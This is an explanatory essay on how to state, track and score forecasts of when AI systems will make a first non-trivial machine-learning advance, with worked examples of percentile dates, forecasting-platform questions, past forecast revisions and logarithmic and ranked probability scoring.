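A modal year is a misleading measure of confidence, because two forecasters may both name 2028 even if one gives it a 12% chance and the other 70%. It also makes disagreements hard to see, as it did when Kokotajlo and Lifland both named 2027.

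The choice between the modal year and the median stops mattering once a single year has more than half of the probability, since both must then fall in that year. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues came close to this by forecasting that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The title of their update included the year but not this condition. Allowing for a possible slowdown can bring the overall chance below half, as in the earlier example that gave 48%. The median then falls after 2027, although the modal year is almost certainly still 2027.

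### A fuller form of statement

Percentile dates give much more information than a single year. In August 2026, before the METR report changed their views, Lifland and colleagues published percentile dates for an Automated Coder (AC), assuming development goes as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
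| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters nearly agree about how soon an AC could arrive. Their 10% dates are within five months of each other, and Kokotajlo and Halstead give the same one. The 90% dates of the three forecasters span four decades.

Readers can sometimes estimate a missing mode from dates like these. Kokotajlo's are about 5, 15 and 44 months after the forecast. Each is roughly three times the one before, which fits a lognormal distribution with σ of about 0.85. The mode would then be 15 × exp(−0.72) ≈ 7 months after the forecast, in March 2027, eight months before the median. This method fails for Lifland, whose 90% date is far too late for a lognormal that fits the other two. Forecasters should therefore state the mode themselves.

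A complete statement for the first advance needs a few more items:

- the event, with a reference to the full definition
- the rule on internal models and unpublished results, and whether the date is that of the event or of its disclosure
- the modal year and its probability
- the median date
- the 10% and 90% dates
- the chance that the event never happens
- any condition, and how likely the forecaster thinks it is to hold

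Forecasters who give a chance of "never" should set a cutoff, such as 2100, because nobody can observe that something will never happen. If that chance is above 10%, there is no 90% date before the cutoff, and they should write "none" for that date. They should give probabilities as numbers, since one reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%.

The conditions attached to a forecast need the most care. A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown is useful to people deciding whether to cause one, but people planning for what will happen need the overall probability. The forecaster can give both, or at least add the chance of a slowdown and the chance of an advance despite one, so that readers can calculate the overall probability.

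The statement below is based on the worked example, with 2027 as year 1. It splits the remaining 32% into 25% for later years and 7% for the advance never happening. The numbers illustrate the format and are not an estimate.

> This forecast, made on December 5, 2026, is for the first non-trivial machine-learning advance made by an AI system, as defined in the attached criteria. Internal models count. So do results that their developers at first keep secret, if dated records come out within three years of the deadline. The advance is dated to the day the system obtained the result. The most likely year is 2028, with a 22% chance. There is a 10% chance that the advance will have happened by the end of 2027, 50% by early 2030 and 90% by 2050. There is a 7% chance that it will not happen before 2100. All these figures assume no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies, an assumption that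 is 80% likely to hold.

An editor with room for only one line could write "an even chance by early 2030, and a 10% chance by the end of 2027, if nobody slows development", which is much harder to misread than "2028".

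## Tracking and scoring these forecasts

Nobody has scored a forecast of the first advance, because no public forecast covers exactly that event. But several groups have tracked forecasts of similar milestones, and most of the difficulties they had would also arise in tracking forecasts of a first advance.

### The State of AI scorecard

The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. *The State of AI Report 2026* appeared on October 8, 2026. Four of the predictions on the State of AI Report scorecard are about AI systems doing research.

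| Year | Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Self-improving agents far surpass the best existing results in a complex environment, such as a major video game or science | Miss |
| 2024 | A major machine-learning conference or workshop accepts a paper generated by an "AI Scientist" | Hit |
| 2025 | Open-ended agents make a meaningful scientific discovery, from hypothesis to paper | Partial |
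| 2026 | An autonomous AI team sets its own agenda and beats human-led model research, given equal time and computing power | Open |

The 2024 prediction counted as a hit only because it included the words "or workshop". The AI Scientist's paper got into a workshop but fell short of the main conference's standard.

The open prediction has a different weakness. It depends on somebody running a fair contest between an AI team and a human-led one, which would be expensive. If nobody does, the authors may have to record a miss even if an AI team could have won.

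Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit. In the State of AI Report's tally a year earlier, the hit rate was 53% overall and 63% for predictions about research. The overall rate fell because only two of the ten predictions from 2025 were hits.

The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, but it publishes a reason for every verdict so that anyone can dispute it. It defines a partial as a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, and it has not always kept to this definition. In 2023 it predicted that somebody would investigate a generative AI media company for misuse during the 2024 US election. It graded this a partial with the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time", although it counted the prediction about self-improving agents,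 which also had not yet come true, as a miss. One generous grade hardly affects an average over 69 predictions, but it would decide the whole result for a forecast of a single event as open to argument as the first advance.

The hit rate is also a poor measure of skill, because the predictions have no probabilities. Someone who predicts only near-certainties will be right almost every time, while 48% could be an excellent record for bold predictions. One of the open forecasts on the scorecard is just "AGI 2027", with no definition or probability, so its authors will have great freedom when they grade it.

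### Questions on forecasting platforms

Questions on forecasting platforms have probabilities that people can update at any time. Those closest to this subject are about company thresholds, authorship and engineering skill.

Manifold's *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1"* quotes the two thresholds for machine-learning research in Google's February 2025 safety framework. A model reaches autonomy level 1 if it can fully automate AI research and development at a cost competitive with people who use AI tools. It reaches uplift level 1 if it can substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) asks when Google will report reaching each one. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) asks the same about Anthropic's levels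 4 and 5 for AI research.

Metaculus' *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* covers NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. Manifold's *AI for AI 1* (2024) asks when an AI will be able to do an intern's machine-learning engineering, and *AI for AI 2* (2024) asks the same about a senior engineer's. FutureSearch (2026) publishes its own estimates rather than pooling a crowd's.

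| Question | Latest available estimate | Forecasters | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google reports autonomy level 1 (Metaculus) | February 11, 2029 | 6 | November 2025 |
| Google reports uplift level 1 (Metaculus) | February 24, 2029 | 6 | November 2025 |
| Anthropic reports level 4 (Metaculus) | August 14, 2027 | 2 | November 2025 |
| Anthropic reports level 5 (Metaculus) | February 22, 2028 | 2 | November 2025 |
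| A leading conference publishes a paper with an AI author before 2028 (Metaculus) | 63% | 118 | June 2026 |
| Intern-level engineering by the start of 2027 (Manifold) | 78% | About 32 | May 2026 |
| Senior-level engineering by the start of 2027 (Manifold) | 50% | About 4 | April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind reports crossing a research threshold by the end of 2027 (FutureSearch) | 31% | One company | October 2026 |
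| OpenAI's "research intern" announcement meets the milestone's wording (FutureSearch) | 43% | One company | October 2026 |

Most of these numbers are the opinions of a handful of people. On Manifold, about four traders gave Google's autonomy threshold a better than even chance by early 2028, roughly a year before the Metaculus date. The two Metaculus dates for Google are only 13 days apart, which is odd because full automation of research is much harder than doubling its pace. This suggests that the forecasters expected Google to report both at once, or that they had not thought much about the difference.

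The authorship question has a reasonable number of forecasters, but its answer depends on who is listed as an author. In September 2025, 95 forecasters put the probability at 80%, according to the related questions listed beside one by Tamay (2019). The estimate then fell to 63% while AI systems were improving quickly. Part of the fall may be because less time remained. But a conference that refuses to list AI systems as authors will also keep the answer at "no", however good the systems' papers are.

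Kalshi's *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025) had the same requirement and resolved "no" in the same year that the AI Scientist counted as a hit for the State of AI Report. Kalshi also bars anyone with important non-public information from trading. This is fair to other traders, but it would exclude the best-informed people from a market on the first advance, since employees of AI companies would know first.

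Neither "AI for AI" milestone requires a first non-trivial advance. The question writer does not expect an intern-level system to develop new algorithms, and a senior-level one has to suggest only minor modifications, such as adding a standard term that keeps a model from overfitting. The question writer also warned that resolution would be somewhat subjective. In May 2026, the intern-level question for January 1, 2026 still showed a 75% chance, four months after the deadline, and traders were by then predicting the question writer's verdict more than the progress of AI.

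FutureSearch's 43% has the same problem, since only the meaning of "autonomous" is in doubt. If the question resolves "yes", a forecaster who said 90% will score better than FutureSearch for having guessed how the resolver would read that word.

### Two forecasters' records

A forecast of a distant event may go unscored for years, but people can still track how it changes. The AI Futures Project has published Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median forecasts for AGI, which it defines here as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

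| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Not recorded |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The oldest entries are approximate. Kokotajlo's 2070 is reconstructed from a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, which is a somewhat different milestone. In 2022, Lifland's date moved earlier after AI systems did much better than expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In 2025, it moved later after the group corrected its model and evidence emerged that AI tools could slow programmers down.

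A forecaster's revisions can be checked before the event happens. A forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030 but expects to say 30% next year should say 30% now, so a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. Both men's medians moved earlier at nearly every revision until 2024, which suggests that they were adjusting too slowly, although the sample is only two people who work together.

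Medians need more care than probabilities. Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and almost five years away three years later. A constant hazard rate would produce the same pattern, so a median that gets no closer is not necessarily a mistake.

The dates moved earlier again in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of the year, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The November update moved their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. How far their dates had slipped by January was therefore a poor guide to the direction of their next revisions.

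### Grading the pace of *AI 2027*

A detailed scenario gives graders more predictions to check than a single date does. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. They expressed the result as a pace, where 100% means the world moved as fast as the scenario. In February they put the overall pace at about 65%, and a preliminary analysis in July raised this to about 75%.

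Some of the forecasts in the average were far off. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% when they grouped the predictions by category, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they counted each prediction separately. They preferred the grouped figures, which are less flattering.

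For time horizons, it was unclear which forecast to score. They were growing at 104% of the pace in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve the group had originally displayed, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the displayed curve, because that is the one readers had seen.

In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. They had also removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. Progress on SWE-bench had been very slow, so dropping it would have raised the average even if nothing else had changed. Dropping expired predictions is reasonable, but a grader who does so should report the pace both with and without them.

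Lifland and colleagues calculated that by November METR's estimates implied AI was speeding up progress by an amount the scenario did not reach until five months later. So the world was ahead of the scenario on this measure, after being behind it on a basket of metrics in the summer. The speedup matters more than the basket for the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher, but it is also less certain.

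### Making Anthropic's prediction testable

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", which it described as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought this very unlikely and tried to make the forecast precise enough to be proved wrong.

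Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned the description of powerful AI into three abilities: automating AI research almost completely, doing the same for most companies' remote scientific work, and automating the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction is false if AI systems obviously have none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. Greenblatt gave powerful AI about a 6% chance by early 2027.

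Anthropic had not given a probability. Its statements ranged from "we expect" to "could", so Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%. A forecaster who says 50% will often be wrong, and Greenblatt accepted that one failure should not count too heavily against the company.

Greenblatt wanted to learn something before July 2027, so he worked backward from powerful AI in March 2027 to the events that should precede it. He did this by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length.

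| Date | What should have happened if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes day-long engineering tasks |
| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers work about 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
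| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three or four times slower than this. He expected that by the end of 2026, engineers would be working 1.75 times as fast and AI systems would typically complete tasks nearly a day long.

Greenblatt's figure of a 1.75-fold speed-up now looks much too low, but there is no good public evidence that AI does virtually all research engineering. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed them up about 12 times, and Cotra reached a rough figure of 10 from METR's assessment. Both exceed even the fast timeline's figure for September. But in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is far short of completing most tasks that would take a person many months, although OpenAI is a different company and research tasks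 are harder to check than engineering tasks.

Greenblatt also wrote down in advance how to react. If June 2026 matched the fast timeline, he would raise the chance of fully automated AI research before May 2027 to about 20%. If 2026 went as he expected, he thought Anthropic should admit its error and rely more on measured trends. Commitments like these make it harder to reinterpret a forecast once the results are in.

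The same method would work for forecasts of the first advance. Someone whose modal year is 2028 could write down a prediction that, by the end of 2027, an agent will have found at least one speedrun improvement that METR would grade "deep", or achieved half of SDPO's gain on a fresh version of InnovationEval. If neither happens, the forecaster should move the date later.

### Forecasters who expected too little

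A few months after setting this test, Greenblatt described his error publicly. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

The error concerned software tasks that are easy to check and require few new ideas. Greenblatt had expected AI systems to have a time horizon about four times as long on these tasks as on METR's test tasks. By early 2026 the ratio seemed to be around 20, and possibly well over 100. An agent can write its own tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat this until its budget runs out, so an occasional bad decision does little harm.

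This is a weaker reason to forecast an earlier first advance than it may seem, because the surprise was greatest where new ideas matter least. Greenblatt also gave agents an AI research task that people had already optimized heavily. The agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They were not very good at finding ideas or choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Prime Intellect and METR later saw much the same thing in the speedrun.

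*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that failed more quickly. In mid-January, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours at 50% reliability, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66. By early March, Cotra expected the year-end figure to exceed 100 hours.

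A lognormal distribution fits the three January numbers well and gives only about a 1% chance of a horizon longer than 100 hours. So the median was too low, and the range was much too narrow. A forecaster who had predicted 24 hours but thought 100 was plausible would have needed a much smaller correction.

Cotra's January forecast also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Several other forecasters thought this a bit high. In March, 10% again seemed about right to her, according to a copy of the post from her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. No public evidence indicates that AI research has been fully automated, and less than four weeks remain. Events given a 10% chance should fail to occur nine times out of ten, so a "no" would not make this a bad forecast.

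The time-horizon forecast may never get a precise score. METR's tasks were already nearly too easy in February, and by November Kinniment and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to AI research had become harder to measure. Anyone writing a question for 2028 should choose a measure that will still distinguish strong models then, or specify a replacement.

Other people's predictions have erred in the opposite direction, so no single correction applies to everyone's dates. jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on LessWrong, found that most of those about 2025 had overestimated progress. This sample is not representative because, as jessicata pointed out, people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot. Greenblatt and Cotra were trying to give calibrated probabilities, and their errors were about 2026, when progress sped up.

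Some of jessicata's verdicts provoked arguments over wording. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata graded this false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a meaningful measure. A reader who also thought Amodei was probably wrong replied that lines were a natural way to understand "90 percent of the code". Even the adoption of a well-known advance can be hard to grade a year later. A prediction that most people would stop using the optimizer Adam within a year was partially correct, because Muon had become popular but had not replaced Adam.

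### Scoring a distribution

Scoring a forecast properly requires the forecaster's probabilities, which a modal year alone doesn't provide. If the forecaster was certain of 2028, the forecast is either perfect or completely wrong, but if they gave that year a 22% chance, a miss is hardly surprising.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is always zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. Its main virtue is that honesty pays. If you believe that an event has a 30% chance and say so, your expected score is

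0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 ≈ −0.61.

If you believe an event has a 30% chance of happening, your expected logarithmic score is −0.69 if you say 50% to sound cautious and −0.76 if you say 10% to sound bold. It is best never to say 0%, because you would score minus infinity if the event happened.

The forecaster from the earlier worked example, here called Ana, gave years 1 to 5 chances of 10%, 22%, 16%, 12% and 8%. Another forecaster, Ben, gave them 6%, 14%, 24%, 18% and 10%. Both put the remaining probability on "later or never".

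| | Ana | Ben | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score if the advance happens in year 2 | ln 0.22 = −1.51 | ln 0.14 = −1.97 | Ana |
| Log score if it happens in year 3 | ln 0.16 = −1.83 | ln 0.24 = −1.43 | Ben |

Suppose an internal model makes the advance in November of year 2 and its developer reveals it in February of year 3. Ana, who favored year 2, wins if the question uses the date of the result, and Ben, who favored year 3, wins if it uses the date of the announcement. The winner depends only on this choice, so anyone publishing a score has to state which date they used. Forecasters who give separate distributions for the event and its disclosure can receive a score for each.

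The logarithmic score gives no credit for near misses. If the advance comes in year 3, Ana gains nothing from having given 22% to year 2. The ranked probability score does credit near misses. For the end of each year, it squares the difference between the forecaster's probability that the advance has happened by then and the outcome, which is 1 if it has happened and 0 if it has not. The score is the sum of these squares over all the years, and lower is better. For an advance in year 2, Ana gets 1.01 and Ben 1.18. For year 3, Ana gets 0.65 and Ben 0.58. Ana still wins in year 2 and Ben in year 3, but Ben's lead is much smaller than Ana's. The credit for near misses makes this a sensible second score for an event whose date may be uncertain by a few months.

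Forecasts can be scored before the event happens. Ana gave a 68% chance that two years would pass without the advance, and Ben gave 80%, so if that happens, their scores so far are −0.39 and −0.22. If the advance then comes in year 3, Ana's hazard rate for that year, 16 ÷ 68 or 23.5%, adds −1.45 to her score. Her total, summed before rounding, is −1.83, the same as in the table. A tracker can publish a running score every January without changing the final result.

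One event is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the first advance came in year 2, that would favor Ana over Ben by only 22 to 14, or about 1.6 to 1. Forecasters who want a meaningful record should also answer many smaller questions about speedrun records, benchmark scores and company reports.

### When to reopen a resolved question

A question about the first advance may resolve on evidence that later turns out to be incomplete. There is good reason to reopen it if new facts about the event emerge, but not if someone only has a new opinion about what the question's wording should have meant.

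| What comes to light after resolution | Reopen? |
|---|---|
| Dated records show that an internal model made the advance before the deadline of a question that resolved "no" | Yes, if the rules count the date of the event and the period for late evidence has not ended |
| Other laboratories cannot reproduce the result behind a "yes" | Yes |
| Company logs show that a person supplied the central idea | Yes |
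| The person resolving the question misread its rules | Yes |
| An AI system makes a far more impressive advance, and the old one now looks minor | No |
| Experts adopt a stricter meaning of "non-trivial" | No, but they can write a new question |

The period for late evidence should have a limit, such as the three years in the backdated wording, or no score will ever be final. A tracker should also keep the original score beside the corrected one. Suppose Ana gives a 32% chance that the advance will happen by the end of year 2, and Ben gives 20%. The question resolves "no", and Ben leads with −0.22 to Ana's −0.39. Records released in year 4 then show that the advance did happen in time. The corrected scores put Ana ahead, with −1.14 to Ben's −1.61.

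Markets cannot easily correct a resolution after they have paid the winners, and the rules of Kalshi's authorship market called for payment 30 minutes after closing. A market that pays out so quickly should use the date of the public announcement, while a platform that only keeps scores can use the date of the event and correct its records later.
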